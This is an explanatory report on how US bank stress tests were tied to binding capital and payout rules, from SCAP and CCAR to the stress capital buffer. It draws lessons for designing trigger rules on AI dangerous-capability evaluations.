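# How evaluation results become binding obligations: from pass/fail bank stress tests to the stress capital buffer, and the choice facing AI regulation

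## Bank capital, stress tests and AI evaluations: the basic terms

A bank stress test is a regulator's projection of how much a bank would lose in a severe, hypothetical recession, and how much of its owners' money would be left afterwards. US supervisors have run these tests on the largest banks since 2009. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model could help someone do serious harm, for example by making a biological weapon or breaking into a computer network. AI companies run these evaluations before they release new models.

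A stress test or an AI evaluation creates an obligation only when there is a trigger rule, which requires a firm to do something, or bars it from doing something, once the test gives a certain result. US bank regulators have written several such rules and seen how banks responded, and people now drafting rules for AI can learn from that experience.

### Capital and the CET1 ratio

The Kansas City Fed's *Understanding the Bank Capital Analysis* defines capital as everything a bank owns minus everything it owes. Capital is a source of funding, not a pile of cash in a vault. It comes from shareholders, who either bought stock or left profits in the bank. Depositors and lenders supplied the rest of the funding and have a right to get it back. Shareholders have no such right, so losses reduce capital first.

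Here is an invented bank, in billions of dollars.

| What the bank owns | Amount | Risk weight | Risk-weighted amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treasury bonds | 20 | 0% | 0 |
| Home mortgages | 40 | 50% | 20 |
| Corporate loans | 40 | 100% | 40 |
| Total | 100 | | 60 |

The bank owes depositors and other lenders $94 billion, so its capital is $6 billion. The Congressional Research Service's *Bank Capital Requirements* (2026) lists the risk weights used here. Regulators use risk weights because a Treasury bond is much less likely to lose value than a loan to a company, and a bank that had to hold the same capital against both would tend to favour the riskier one. The weighted total, $60 billion, is the bank's risk-weighted assets.

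Regulators recognise several grades of capital. The best is common equity tier 1, or CET1, which is roughly common stock plus retained profits. All $6 billion of this bank's capital qualifies, so:

CET1 ratio = CET1 capital ÷ risk-weighted assets = 6 ÷ 60 = 10%

Suppose companies default and the bank writes off $3 billion of loans. It now owns $97 billion and still owes $94 billion, so its capital has halved to $3 billion. Risk-weighted assets have fallen to $57 billion, and the capital ratio is 5.3%. The depositors have lost nothing. Another $3 billion of losses would leave the shareholders with nothing, and any further losses would fall on depositors and lenders, or on the government that insures the deposits.

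The ratio can also drop without any loss. If the original bank sells its Treasury bonds and lends the $20 billion to companies, its capital stays at $6 billion but its risk-weighted assets rise to $80 billion, so its ratio falls to 7.5%.

Every US bank must have a CET1 ratio of at least 4.5%. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, supervises large banks and requires them to add a stress capital buffer of at least 2.5%, which depends partly on their stress test results, plus a surcharge for the biggest and most complex (Federal Reserve, 2025). If the invented bank is treated as a large bank with the smallest buffer and no surcharge, it needs 7%. It meets this comfortably at 10%, while at 5.3% it is still above the 4.5% minimum but has used up most of its buffer.

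The weights are regulators' estimates, and they have been badly wrong. According to the Congressional Research Service, banks bought highly rated mortgage-backed securities before 2008 partly because these paid more than other assets with the same weight. The securities then lost far more than expected. The CET1 ratio is therefore a convention with known faults, but supervisors can use published rules to calculate it for every bank as a single number in the same unit.

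### Why a ban on dividends is a penalty

If the invented bank sells $1 billion of Treasury bonds and pays the cash to its shareholders as a dividend, its capital falls to $5 billion and its ratio to 8.3%. Buying back its own shares has the same effect. A supervisor who wants a bank to hold more capital can therefore block dividends and buybacks.

Restricting payouts can lower a bank's share price, even though the retained profit stays in a company the shareholders own. In March 2020 the European Central Bank recommended that banks in the euro area not pay dividends or buy back shares. Andreeva, Bochmann and Schneider (2023), in *Evaluating the impact of dividend restrictions on euro area bank market values*, estimate that the recommendation itself cut bank share prices by around 7% over the following two weeks. Investors would get their cash later and had become less sure of future payouts,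 so they wanted a higher return for holding bank shares.

That episode is only a rough guide to what a ban would cost a single bank after a poor test, because the recommendation covered the whole sector during a pandemic. A ban on one bank would give investors bad news about that bank in particular, so the fall could well be larger. US payout limits also affect managers directly, because they cover discretionary bonuses as well as dividends and buybacks.

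### What a supervisory stress test does

The Federal Reserve (2026) writes a scenario, collects data on each bank's finances and risks, and feeds both into its own models. In the 2026 scenario, unemployment rises to 10%, house prices fall by 30%, commercial property prices by 39% and share prices by 58%. The models project each bank's revenue, losses and capital over nine quarters. The main result is the lowest CET1 ratio the bank reaches in that period. For the 32 banks in the 2026 test, the Federal Reserve (2026) projected losses of about $708 billion. Their combined CET1 ratio started at 12.8%, fell to 11.2% and ended at 12.7%.

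The low point matters because a bank can fail partway through a recession, even if its capital would have recovered by the end. In the Federal Reserve's *Results for Banks under the Severely Adverse Scenario* (2026), Goldman Sachs's capital ratio starts at 14.3%, falls to 11.4% and finishes at 16.5%. First Citizens's ratio falls from 11.2% to 6.7% and does not recover. Its low point is the lowest of the 32 banks, but still above the 4.5% minimum.

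A stress test also picks up differences that risk weights miss. Most corporate loans carry the same 100% weight whichever bank makes them, yet projected loss rates on commercial and industrial loans ranged from 3.4% at one bank to 48.5% at another.

The Fed publishes each bank's stressed capital ratio to a tenth of a percentage point, but the ratio depends on the scenario the Fed chooses. The Levy Economics Institute's *Smoothing the Stress Test* (2026) objects that the Fed's scenarios always have interest rates falling as unemployment rises, so the Fed never tests banks against a recession in which rates stay high.

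Kathryn Judge writes that when a bank is short of capital, the regulator usually makes it suspend dividends and share buybacks until it has built up more. Her account of bank stress tests, in *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*, is meant for people who design AI tests.

### What a capability evaluation of an AI model gives

Ordinary AI benchmarks measure whether a model can do certain tasks. An evaluation for danger has to compare what a particular person could do with the model against what the same person could already do without it. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, uses this standard and gives an example of how much the result depends on the task testers choose. In one study, people without expertise who used an advanced model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable protocol for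 recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. In a separate trial, 153 participants had to do multistage work in a real laboratory, and the researchers found no significant effect from AI. Both results can be right, but they would lead someone worried about novices making weapons to opposite conclusions.

Some results are scores, and a score can be hard to interpret even when it falls at a threshold. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports the AI company's tests of a single model, offered under two names with stricter and looser safeguards. In a test of running online influence campaigns, a version with no safeguards scored within the range Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. The company classed the result as inconclusive because the test seemed too easy to measure anything further and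 the targets were simulated people.

Scores also depend on the resources a model is given. Claude Mythos 5.1 was limited to two hours of tool use and a million tokens (units of text) for a task in designing RNA sequences. *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside assessment, estimates that the human participants had two to ten times the resources. The model might have scored higher with more time and tokens.

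Other results are expert judgements. Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 could not stand in for the rare specialists needed to develop a new chemical or biological weapon. The outside reviewers agreed, but pointed out that the company may have relied on fewer than ten experts, only three of whom gave feedback on chemical weapons. Anthropic had also decided that an earlier model, Mythos 5, did not cross this threshold, the same result as for the models before it, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models".

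Sometimes testers cannot reach a clear score or a firm judgement, and cannot rule out a danger. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. A banking equivalent would be a supervisor who cannot calculate a bank's capital ratio or rule out that the bank is insolvent, but still has to decide about its dividend.

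AI evaluation results have no common unit that does for dangerous capability what the capital ratio does for a bank's strength.

### The parts of a trigger rule

A regulator can run a test with no trigger rule in force. In February 2026 the Federal Reserve Board voted to keep banks' stress capital buffers unchanged until 2027 while it revised its models. The test went ahead that summer, but no bank's required capital changed because of it.

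Anyone writing a trigger rule has to settle five things:

- the quantity that someone measures;
- the threshold or formula that turns the measurement into a duty;
- the consequence for the firm;
- who decides that the firm has reached the threshold;
- whether the consequence then follows automatically or needs a further decision.

The US payout limits are set out in *Capital conservation buffer, countercyclical capital buffer amount, and GSIB surcharge*, in the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations. They depend on how far a bank's capital ratio is above the minimum, compared with the buffer the bank ought to have. For example, a bank with a CET1 ratio of 6% is 1.5 percentage points above the 4.5% minimum. If its required buffer is 2.5%, it has 60% of that buffer and may pay out no more than 40% of a measure of its recent profit. The limit applies without a ruling, as soon as the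 quarter's figures put the bank at that level. The bank may ask the Federal Reserve Board for an exception, which the Board may grant if the payment would not endanger the bank or defeat the purpose of the rule.

The same five questions are harder to answer for AI. A company's frontier safety framework is its published policy on which evaluation results lead to which safeguards or decisions. It usually relies on a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which the company must do more. OpenAI defines its "High" threshold as capabilities that "significantly increase existing risk vectors for severe harm". When a threshold is defined in words, whoever interprets them has most of the power to decide whether it has been reached. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades such policies and quotes OpenAI's, notes that a group inside the company reviews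 and approves the descriptions of risk on which the threshold is based, and recommends that OpenAI commit to having outsiders validate them.

### Verdict, steps and slope

The formula in a trigger rule can take one of three basic forms. Suppose a test measures how much a model helps a beginner carry out a cyberattack, with scores from 0 to 100, and a model scores 62.

A verdict has two outcomes, pass and fail. If the line is at 60, a developer whose model scores 60 may not release it, but with a score of 59 it could release the model the next day with no extra duties. A cliff (economists call it a notch) is a point where a tiny change in the result causes a large jump in the obligation. A firm close to one has an obvious reason to try to influence its score.

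A stepped rule divides the scale into bands. For example, a developer might have no obligation for a score below 40, but have to give outside testers access to the model for 20 days at scores from 40 up to 60, 60 days from 60 up to 80, and 120 days at 80 or above. A score of 59 would then require 20 days and a score of 62 would require 60. The requirement still jumps at each threshold, but there are more jumps, and each is smaller, than with a single cutoff.

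On a slope, the duty rises in proportion to the result. If the rule requires two days of outside testing for every point above 40, the model that scores 62 needs 44 days and one that scores 59 needs 38. If the test is noisy and a second run would have given 59 instead of 62, the developer's duty changes by only six days. Under the verdict, the same change in score would have replaced a ban with no duty at all.

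Steps and slopes both produce graded obligations, duties whose size depends on the test result. Bank regulators use both, sometimes on the same bank. Since 1991 US law has sorted insured banks into steps by their capital. On the CET1 measure, a bank below 4.5% is "undercapitalized", so it may not pay dividends and has 45 days to submit a plan for restoring its capital. Below 3% it faces further measures, which can include having to sell voting shares, and a bank with even less capital may be taken over by the federal deposit insurer. The stress capital buffer, which replaced a flat 2.5% buffer for large banks under the Federal Reserve's *Regulations Q, Y, and YY* (2020), is a slope with a floor, but the payout limits that enforce it are steps.

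The shapes also differ in what they require of the measurement. A verdict requires one threshold in the right place. Steps require several thresholds and a test that at least ranks models in the right order. A slope works only if a point is worth about the same along the whole scale, since going from 41 to 42 adds the same two days as going from 78 to 79. That is a guess for a score on a set of hacking tasks, but a reasonable assumption for a bank, because one percent of risk-weighted assets is the same amount of money to absorb losses whether the ratio is 6% or 12%.

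## Attaching a public verdict to a test: the US bank tests of 2009 to 2019

The first US supervisory stress test set an amount of capital for each bank to add, rather than giving it a pass or fail. The Federal Reserve and two other regulators began the test, called the Supervisory Capital Assessment Program (SCAP), in February 2009, during the financial crisis. They examined the 19 largest US bank holding companies (the parent companies that own banks), which together held two-thirds of the banking system's assets. In May they published the dollar amount each company would have to add, which was zero for nine of them.

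Public verdicts came afterwards, when the Fed turned the emergency exercise into an annual review.

### SCAP sent ten banks a bill

In March 2009 the banks submitted their own estimates of losses and earnings over two years, both for the economy that forecasters expected and for a worse one. In *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program*, Fed chairman Bernanke (2009) explained that more than 150 examiners and analysts then corrected those estimates, compared the banks with one another and checked the figures against statistical models. They concluded that the 19 banks would lose about $600 billion in 2009 and 2010 in the worse economy. The projected loss rate on loans was 9.1%, higher than US banks had suffered in any two years since 1920, including during the Great Depression.

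Supervisors set two capital targets that each firm should still meet at the end of 2010 if those losses happened. Tier 1 capital, which includes some preferred stock, should be at least 6% of risk-weighted assets, and "tier 1 common" capital, the forerunner of today's CET1, should be at least 4%.

For a bank with $500 billion of risk-weighted assets, the 4% target comes to $20 billion. If supervisors project that it would have $15 billion left, it must raise $5 billion. If they project $19.9 billion, it must raise $0.1 billion, and if they project $20.1 billion, it must raise nothing. SCAP was a slope in the terms of the previous section, because the amount a bank had to raise barely changed when its projected capital crossed the target.

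*The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program* (Federal Reserve, 2009) put the banks' combined capital shortfall at $185 billion, based on their accounts for the end of 2008. By May 2009, asset sales, share exchanges and better earnings than the scenario assumed had covered $110 billion of it. Ten firms still needed about $75 billion. Bank of America needed $33.9 billion, Wells Fargo $13.7 billion, the car lender GMAC $11.5 billion and PNC only $0.6 billion.

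The additional capital Citigroup needed fell from $92.6 billion to $5.5 billion after supervisors counted, among other things, an exchange of preferred shares for common shares that it had announced in February. Such an exchange brings in no new money, but it increases common equity, which absorbs losses first. The ten firms were short of common equity, although nearly all of them had enough tier 1 capital in total.

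The ten banks had 30 days to write a plan for their supervisor to approve and six months to carry it out. The Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas (2009) reported that their tier 1 common capital had risen by more than $77 billion by November.

The Treasury had made what Bernanke called a "firm commitment" to supply capital to banks that could not find private investors, by buying preferred stock that could later convert into common equity. Judge argues that this money made a rigorous public test possible. Congress had already given the Treasury $700 billion, and regulators are reluctant to publish bad news about banks unless they can contain the damage. Without a committed source of capital, announcing a shortfall might have started the panic that regulators feared.

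Publishing the results broke with practice, since US supervisors normally keep examination findings confidential. It seems to have worked. Feldberg (2024), a former Fed analyst who had covered several of the banks, recalls in the congressional testimony *Stress Testing* that publication calmed investors' worst fears. But investors got the results and the government's promise together, so it is hard to say how much of the calm came from each.

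The Fed said at the time that the SCAP amounts were not a new capital standard and that it did not expect banks to maintain them. US regulators therefore used a graded obligation once before adopting a verdict for the routine version of the test, so the history is not a steady progression from crude verdicts to refined formulas.

### The annual review and its two grounds for objection

The Comprehensive Capital Analysis and Review (CCAR) began in 2011. Under a rule the Fed adopted that November, every US bank holding company with at least $50 billion of assets had to submit a capital plan each year. The plan covered nine quarters and listed the dividends and share buybacks the bank wanted to make. The Fed then decided whether to object to the plan.

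The Fed could object to a bank's capital plan on quantitative grounds. Its staff projected the bank's capital through a severe recession, assuming the bank would keep making its planned payouts as its losses grew. The tier 1 common ratio had to stay at 5% or more in every quarter, and several other capital ratios had to stay above their ordinary minimums. The Federal Reserve's *Comprehensive Capital Analysis and Review 2012* (2012) explains that the 5% was a judgement, based on historical data on large US banks, about how much common equity they needed to survive unexpected losses.

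The Fed could also object to the way a bank planned its capital. For this qualitative objection, examiners asked whether the bank had identified all its important risks, whether its assumptions and models were reasonable, and whether its board and internal controls provided adequate checks on the process. The Fed could reject a plan on these grounds even if the bank had plenty of capital, as it did in 2013 with BB&T, whose capital ratio after stress was 7.7%.

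After an objection of either sort, a bank had to submit a new plan and could make no payouts without the Fed's written permission. In practice, the Fed typically let existing dividends continue but refused any increase over the previous year, according to the Federal Reserve's *Comprehensive Capital Analysis and Review 2014* (2014). The usual penalty was therefore publicity and no increase in payouts to shareholders.

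The following record comes from the Fed's annual reports, the Federal Reserve (2013) announcement, and American Banker's *Nine banks that have fallen short on the Fed's stress tests*, which is the source for 2016 and for some of the reasons for the verdicts.

| Year | Too little capital after stress | Weak capital planning |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Ally, Citigroup, MetLife, SunTrust | Not in the Fed's report |
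| 2013 | Ally | BB&T |
| 2014 | Zions | Citigroup, HSBC, RBS Citizens, Santander |
| 2015 | None | Deutsche Bank Trust, Santander |
| 2016 | None | Deutsche Bank Trust, Santander |
| 2017 | None | None |

In 2012 the Fed published each bank's ratios but sent its decisions to the banks individually, so the 2012 row lists banks that fell below a minimum. American Banker reported low points of 4.9% for Citigroup, 4.8% for SunTrust and 2.5% for Ally. MetLife fell below the minimum on a different ratio. The news about Citigroup "stunned many industry watchers", the Associated Press (2012) reported, and the next day the bank denied having failed. Whether it had failed was open to argument, because the 4.9% assumed that Citigroup would make every payout it had proposed.

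Within two years of first publishing results, the Fed had also added an outcome between pass and fail, which the table leaves out. In 2013 it let JPMorgan Chase and Goldman Sachs go ahead with their payouts but told them to fix weaknesses in their planning and submit new plans by the end of the third quarter. Bank of America got the same treatment in 2015, according to the Federal Reserve's *Comprehensive Capital Analysis and Review 2015* (2015), and so did Capital One in 2017.

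### The 2014 decisions

In March 2014 the Federal Reserve approved 25 of 30 capital plans (Federal Reserve, 2014). Its decisions followed the main ratio only loosely, as a selection of the banks shows.

| Bank | Lowest tier 1 common ratio under stress | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| RBS Citizens | 9.0% | Objection to planning |
| Santander | 7.9% | Objection to planning |
| HSBC | 6.6% | Objection to planning |
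| Citigroup | 6.5% | Objection to planning |
| Goldman Sachs | 5.7%, then 6.1% | Cleared after cutting its payouts |
| JPMorgan Chase | 5.5% | Cleared |
| Bank of America | 5.0%, then 5.3% | Cleared after cutting its payouts |
| Zions | 4.4% | Objection on the numbers |

Zions, a regional bank based in Utah, started with a ratio of 10.5%, which fell to 4.4% in the Fed's recession scenario, below the 5% minimum. The Fed found no critical fault in its planning, so Zions failed on the ratio alone. Some press reports, including one in Banker & Tradesman, gave the ratio as 3.6%, which is also below the minimum. That figure probably comes from a companion test required by the Dodd-Frank Act, the main US banking law passed after the crisis, in which the Fed uses standard assumptions about payouts instead of the bank's own plan.

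Citigroup is a harder case, because it could have read all the published criteria and still not known whether the Fed would object to its plan. The Fed said the bank had made considerable progress on risk management, but faulted its projections of revenue and losses in parts of its global business and the scenarios it had designed for its own stress tests. Supervisors had raised some of these problems before. The Fed wrote that no single deficiency was serious enough for an objection, but that together they made the bank's planning unreliable. It also said that it held the largest and most complex banks to a higher standard.

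### How a second try turned the minimum into a cap on payouts

Bank of America and Goldman Sachs first came in with leverage ratios of 3.9%, below the required 4%. The leverage ratio compares tier 1 capital with total assets and ignores risk weights. Bank of America also missed a second minimum, by an amount too small to show after rounding. Before deciding whether to object, the Fed showed banks its preliminary figures and let them revise their plans once, but only by cutting planned payouts. The cuts raised Bank of America's leverage ratio to 4.1% and Goldman's to 4.2%, and the Fed objected to neither plan.

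This second try, which *American Banker* called a "mulligan" after the free extra shot in casual golf, altered what the threshold did. Take the bank with $500 billion of risk-weighted assets again, and suppose the recession would leave it with $30 billion of common equity if it paid nothing out. The 5% minimum comes to $25 billion. So, leaving aside the timing of payments within the nine quarters:

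largest payout the bank can plan = capital left after stress − 5% of risk-weighted assets = 30 − 25 = $5 billion

If the bank asks to pay out $7 billion, the Fed's preliminary ratio is 4.6%. The bank cuts its request to $5 billion and passes. If the projected losses had been $1 billion larger, it would have had to cut its request to $4 billion. In this range, each extra dollar of projected loss reduces the bank's payouts by one dollar, even though the published result is still "no objection".

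Some banks could still fail. A bank whose capital would fall below the minimum even if it paid out nothing could not pass by cutting its planned payouts, and a bank that revised its plan might cut too little. A bank could also decline to revise, as Zions did. The Fed published the capital ratios from before and after the cuts, so investors could see which banks had needed a second try.

A small error in the test does limited harm because the permitted payouts change gradually with the ratio. For the invented bank, an error of a tenth of a percentage point in the ratio changes the permitted payouts by $0.5 billion. Errors of that size were quite possible. After the 2014 review, Bank of America told the Fed that it had submitted wrong data, and the Fed lowered the bank's ratios. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, later criticised the Fed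 for not analysing how its modelling choices affected the overall results, even though those results could limit a bank's dividends.

Banks had no comparable way to avoid a qualitative objection, because they could not make up for weak governance by cutting a planned dividend. By 2014 most of the risk of failing came from the qualitative review, which depended on judgement, and every objection in the next two years was on qualitative grounds.

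### Did the public verdict work?

The Fed wanted to give banks a strong reason to fix weaknesses it had seen in the crisis, when many could not measure their own risks properly. A public objection gave them a stronger reason than a confidential letter might have, because it named the bank, blocked payouts that shareholders expected, and brought the matter to the directors, whose oversight of capital planning was part of the assessment. *Banker & Tradesman* linked the departure of Citigroup's previous chief executive to the bank's 2012 result.

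The growth in bank capital is weaker evidence for the effect of public verdicts than it looks, because most of it came before them. The Fed credits CCAR in part for large banks more than doubling their capital after the crisis. But the Federal Reserve (2012) reported that the 19 SCAP banks had raised their tier 1 common ratio from 5.4% in early 2009 to 10.4% by the end of 2011, before it had published any bank's CCAR result. They did this partly by paying out less, under pressure from the Fed. Common dividends took 15% of their net income in 2011, compared with 38% in 2006. By the end of 2016 the ratio for a larger group of banks was 12.5%, on a somewhat different definition, but new capital rules adopted in 2013 were also pushing banks to hold more capital.

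The evidence on planning is better, though it comes mostly from the banks and the Fed themselves. Several banks told the GAO that the stress tests had improved their risk management and capital planning. BB&T resubmitted its plan after the Fed objected to it in 2013, and the Fed had not objected again by 2017. In the 2018 review, the Fed found that most banks met its expectations for capital planning or came close.

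No bank failed the 2017 review, but that result should carry little weight. Before the review, the Federal Reserve exempted 20 smaller and simpler banks from the qualitative assessment, including Santander. Deutsche Bank Trust also faced only the numerical test, because its parent had moved its US business into a new holding company whose plan went through a confidential review. Both banks that had failed on planning in 2015 and 2016 therefore passed in 2017 without another public judgment of their planning.

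Banks complained most about surprise. When the Fed asked for comments in 2018, several respondents argued that a sudden public objection could set off a damaging market reaction, and that supervisors should deal with poor planning through their ordinary private channels. The complaint is strongest for a decision like Citigroup's, which rested on smaller faults that added up, although supervisors had already warned the bank about some of them. Russell Hughes, a product manager at Primatics Financial, told *Banker & Tradesman* that Citigroup's failure was a surprise, but that HSBC and RBS had had a long time to prepare and regulators had been clear about what they expected.

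It is uncertain how much the stigma of failing harmed banks. When Ally failed the test in 2013 with a stressed ratio of 1.5%, by far the lowest of the 18 banks, Standard & Poor's (2013) left its credit rating and outlook unchanged. However, rating agencies look at the risk to lenders, and a block on payouts leaves the bank more money to repay them. Shareholders had more reason to dislike a failure, because the blocked payouts would have gone to them.

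Banks said they wrote extra documentation and built extra models to reduce the risk of a public objection. The Fed estimated that dropping the qualitative objection would save each of the largest banks about 3,000 hours of record-keeping a year, a quarter of the total. Some of that work may have been the better planning the Fed wanted, but the estimate does not separate it from work done just to avoid an objection.

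The numerical test had a different flaw. It was a second capital regime that did not fit well with the first. Zions exceeded every ordinary capital minimum by a wide margin before stress, but it still could not raise its payouts. The ordinary rules had automatic payout limits that would force a bank to cut its dividends and buybacks if it ran low on capital in a recession, while CCAR assumed that the bank would continue them. Banks therefore had to hold capital in advance for nine quarters of planned dividends and buybacks, including payouts that the ordinary rules might have stopped, according to the Federal Reserve's *Amendments to Capital Planning and Stress Testing Requirements*. In 2020 the Fed merged the two regimes by replacing the numerical objection with the stress capital buffer.

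### How the Fed ended the qualitative objection

The Fed withdrew the qualitative objection in stages. After the 2017 exemption, the Federal Reserve's *Amendments to the Capital Plan Rule* (2019) released any bank that had gone through four yearly assessments and passed the fourth. ABA Banking Journal's *Fed to Phase Out ‘Qualitative Objection’ Component of CCAR Process* (2019) reported that this left five banks subject to the objection in the 2019 review, all with foreign parents. For them the objection would end at the end of 2020, but a bank that failed in its fourth year would remain subject to it until it passed. No bank failed in its fourth year, and in early 2021 the Fed deleted the remaining references to the objection from its rules.

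The Fed said it was ending the objection because banks had improved their planning and built up capital. It kept the objection for newcomers for a few more years so that they would face the same pressure. Two commenters wanted to keep it for all banks, and one of them argued that the threat of an objection discouraged banks from submitting bad data. Bank of America's 2014 error is mixed evidence for that argument. Bad data reached the test despite the threat, but the bank admitted the error after the Fed had already cleared its plan.

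Supervisors still judge large banks' capital planning by the same standards, through examinations during the year and a rating system the Fed adopted in 2018, which has a separate component for capital planning. A bank with poor practices can receive a deficient rating and, if the problems are serious enough, an enforcement action. The Fed also kept the power to publicly order a bank to cut payouts if it finds the bank's planning or finances unsafe.

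## Calculating a requirement from a test result: the stress capital buffer

The stress capital buffer (SCB) combined CCAR's numerical test with the ordinary capital rule. The Fed now uses the test result to calculate how large a bank's buffer must be, and the automatic payout limits enforce that requirement.

### From a speech to a rule

The idea goes back to *Next Steps in the Evolution of Stress Testing*, a speech by Fed governor Daniel Tarullo (2016), which described two ways in which the rules did not fit together. CCAR assumed that payouts would continue throughout a recession. It also left out the surcharge, the extra capital that the Fed requires of the eight US banks whose failure would do the most damage to the financial system. For most of the eight, CCAR was the tighter rule, so the surcharge had little effect on how much capital they needed. Tarullo put this down to the order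 in which the Fed had written its rules.

In the speech's example, a bank's CET1 ratio falls from 13% to 8% in the test, so its buffer is 5%, the size of the fall. With the 4.5% minimum and a 3% surcharge added, the bank needs a ratio of 12.5% to avoid limits on its payouts.

Some banks replied that this would count the same risks twice, because only the eight faced two parts of the stress test: a market crash and the default of the bank's largest trading partner. Tarullo answered that those parts measure what the bank would lose, while the surcharge reflects the harm its failure would do to others.

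The Federal Reserve formally proposed the stress capital buffer in April 2018. Its *Amendments to the Regulatory Capital, Capital Plan, and Stress Test Rules* (2018) argued that a buffer based on a bank's stress test results would reflect that bank's own risks, and that banks would no longer have to plan around two regimes. It also proposed a second buffer, based on how far a bank's leverage ratio fell in the test.

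By November, Quarles (2018), the Fed's vice chair for supervision, wanted changes. In *Beginning Stress Testing's New Chapter*, he worried that requirements would swing from year to year, opposed the leverage buffer, and wanted banks to know their test results before they decided their payouts. He also favoured dropping the requirement to hold capital in advance for dividends.

The Board adopted the final rule on 4 March 2020, after receiving 26 comments on the proposal. It dropped the leverage buffer but kept the dividend requirement. The rule covers bank holding companies with at least $100 billion of assets, and the first buffers took effect that October. According to the Federal Reserve (2020), banks would have to meet eight capital requirements instead of 13.

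### The formula and a worked example

SCB = the larger of:

- 2.5%
- (starting CET1 ratio − lowest projected CET1 ratio) + (four quarters of planned dividends ÷ risk-weighted assets)

A hypothetical bank has $500 billion of risk-weighted assets and $60 billion of CET1 capital, a ratio of 12.0%. In the Fed's stress test, that ratio falls to a low of 9.0%. The bank plans to pay $3 billion in dividends over the four quarters that count toward the buffer.

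- Fall in the ratio: 12.0% − 9.0% = 3.0%
- Dividends: 3 ÷ 500 = 0.6%
- SCB: 3.0% + 0.6% = 3.6%, which is above the 2.5% floor

Now add the 4.5% minimum, and suppose the bank also has a surcharge of 1.0%.

Full requirement = 4.5% + 3.6% + 1.0% = 9.1%, or $45.5 billion

At 12.0% the bank has 2.9 percentage points, or $14.5 billion, more than it needs. (The Fed can also switch on a further buffer of up to 2.5% when credit is growing too fast. The example leaves it at zero.)

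The SCB looks like a new kind of rule, but most of it is the old CCAR test with the terms moved around. A bank passed the numerical part of CCAR if:

starting ratio − fall under stress − planned payouts ≥ minimum

It is free of payout limits under the SCB if:

current ratio > minimum + fall under stress + planned dividends + surcharge

The surcharge is new and fewer payouts count, but the arithmetic is otherwise the same. The big change is in how the Fed uses it. Under CCAR, the Fed compared the two sides once a year and announced whether the bank had passed. Now the Fed calculates the right-hand side once a year, and the bank must compare its actual capital with that figure at the end of every quarter.

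This separates how risky a bank is from whether it has enough capital, two things that CCAR had combined. If a second bank falls from 10.0% to 7.0% and plans the same dividends, it gets the same SCB of 3.6%, because only the size of the fall matters. With the same surcharge, it also needs 9.1%. It has only 0.9 points to spare, but that does not count against it in the test.

The Federal Reserve set the buffer as a percentage, rather than the fixed dollar amount one commenter wanted, so that the requirement would grow with the bank. If the invented bank expands its risk-weighted assets from $500 billion to $550 billion during the year, its 9.1% requirement rises from $45.5 billion to about $50 billion. A buffer fixed in dollars would not increase to cover the losses those added assets could suffer in a recession.

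### Why dividends count and buybacks do not

The Fed based this choice on the 2008 crisis. Large banks began cutting share buybacks early but kept dividends near their old level through 2008. Investors tend to read a dividend cut as a sign of lasting trouble, so a bank may keep paying when it ought to stop. The Fed therefore assumes that a bank under stress will stop its buybacks but try to maintain its dividend for a year.

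The calculation includes only the dividends planned for the fourth to seventh quarters of the projection. The projection starts in January, so these quarters run from October to the following September, the same 12 months in which the new buffer applies.

For a bank above the floor, each extra dollar of planned dividends adds a dollar to required capital. If the invented bank raises its annual dividend from $3 billion to $4 billion, its SCB rises from 3.6% to 3.8%, which adds $1 billion (0.2% of $500 billion) to its required capital. Buybacks don't add to the SCB, but they reduce the capital the bank has available to meet it.

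The add-on also replaced a fixed threshold. Since the first CCAR, the Fed had given extra scrutiny to plans to pay more than 30% of earnings as dividends. Tarullo did not want to raise the threshold, because banks might treat the new figure as a target. The add-on rises with every dollar of dividends, so it gives banks no threshold to aim for.

Banks can still change their plans after seeing their results, as they could under CCAR, and they have two business days to do so after the Fed sends them their SCB. Under CCAR they could only cut payouts at that point, but now they can also raise them, and any increase in the dividends that count toward the buffer is added to it.

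### What happens as capital falls

A bank that drops below its full requirement but still meets the 4.5% minimum is in its buffer and may keep operating under the payout limits. The eCFR text sets a separate limit for each quartile of the buffer. The limits apply to eligible retained income, a measure of recent profit.

The invented bank's buffer is 4.6% (the SCB of 3.6% plus the 1.0% surcharge), so each quartile is 1.15 percentage points wide. Suppose the bank earned $2 billion in each of the last four quarters and paid it all out. Its eligible retained income under the current definition is $2 billion.

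| CET1 ratio at the end of the last quarter | Share of the buffer left | Payout limit | Most it may pay this quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 9.1% | More than 100% | None | No limit |
| Above 7.95%, up to 9.1% | 75% to 100% | 60% | $1.2 billion |
| Above 6.8%, up to 7.95% | 50% to 75% | 40% | $0.8 billion |
| Above 5.65%, up to 6.8% | 25% to 50% | 20% | $0.4 billion |
| 5.65% or less | 25% or less | 0% | Nothing |

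The planned dividend is $0.75 billion a quarter. At a ratio of 8.5% the bank can still pay it and has $0.45 billion left for bonuses and buybacks. At 7.5% the dividend uses nearly the whole allowance. At 6.5% the bank has to cut the dividend by almost half, even if it pays no bonuses, and at 5.5% it can pay nothing.

These amounts would shrink in a real recession, because the bank's profits would be falling too. Under a separate provision, the bank may make no payouts, whichever quartile it is in, if its eligible retained income is negative and its capital above the minimum is less than its SCB (for this bank, a ratio below 8.1%). The bank also has to check its other capital ratios, and the strictest limit applies.

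The limits replaced much of the need for Fed permission. Under CCAR, a bank generally needed approval to pay out more than it had planned. It may now exceed its plan without approval, as long as it stays within the limits and notifies the Fed within 15 days. Some commenters thought this gave banks too much freedom. The Fed kept the approval requirement for special cases, such as when a bank has to submit a new plan because its risks have changed.

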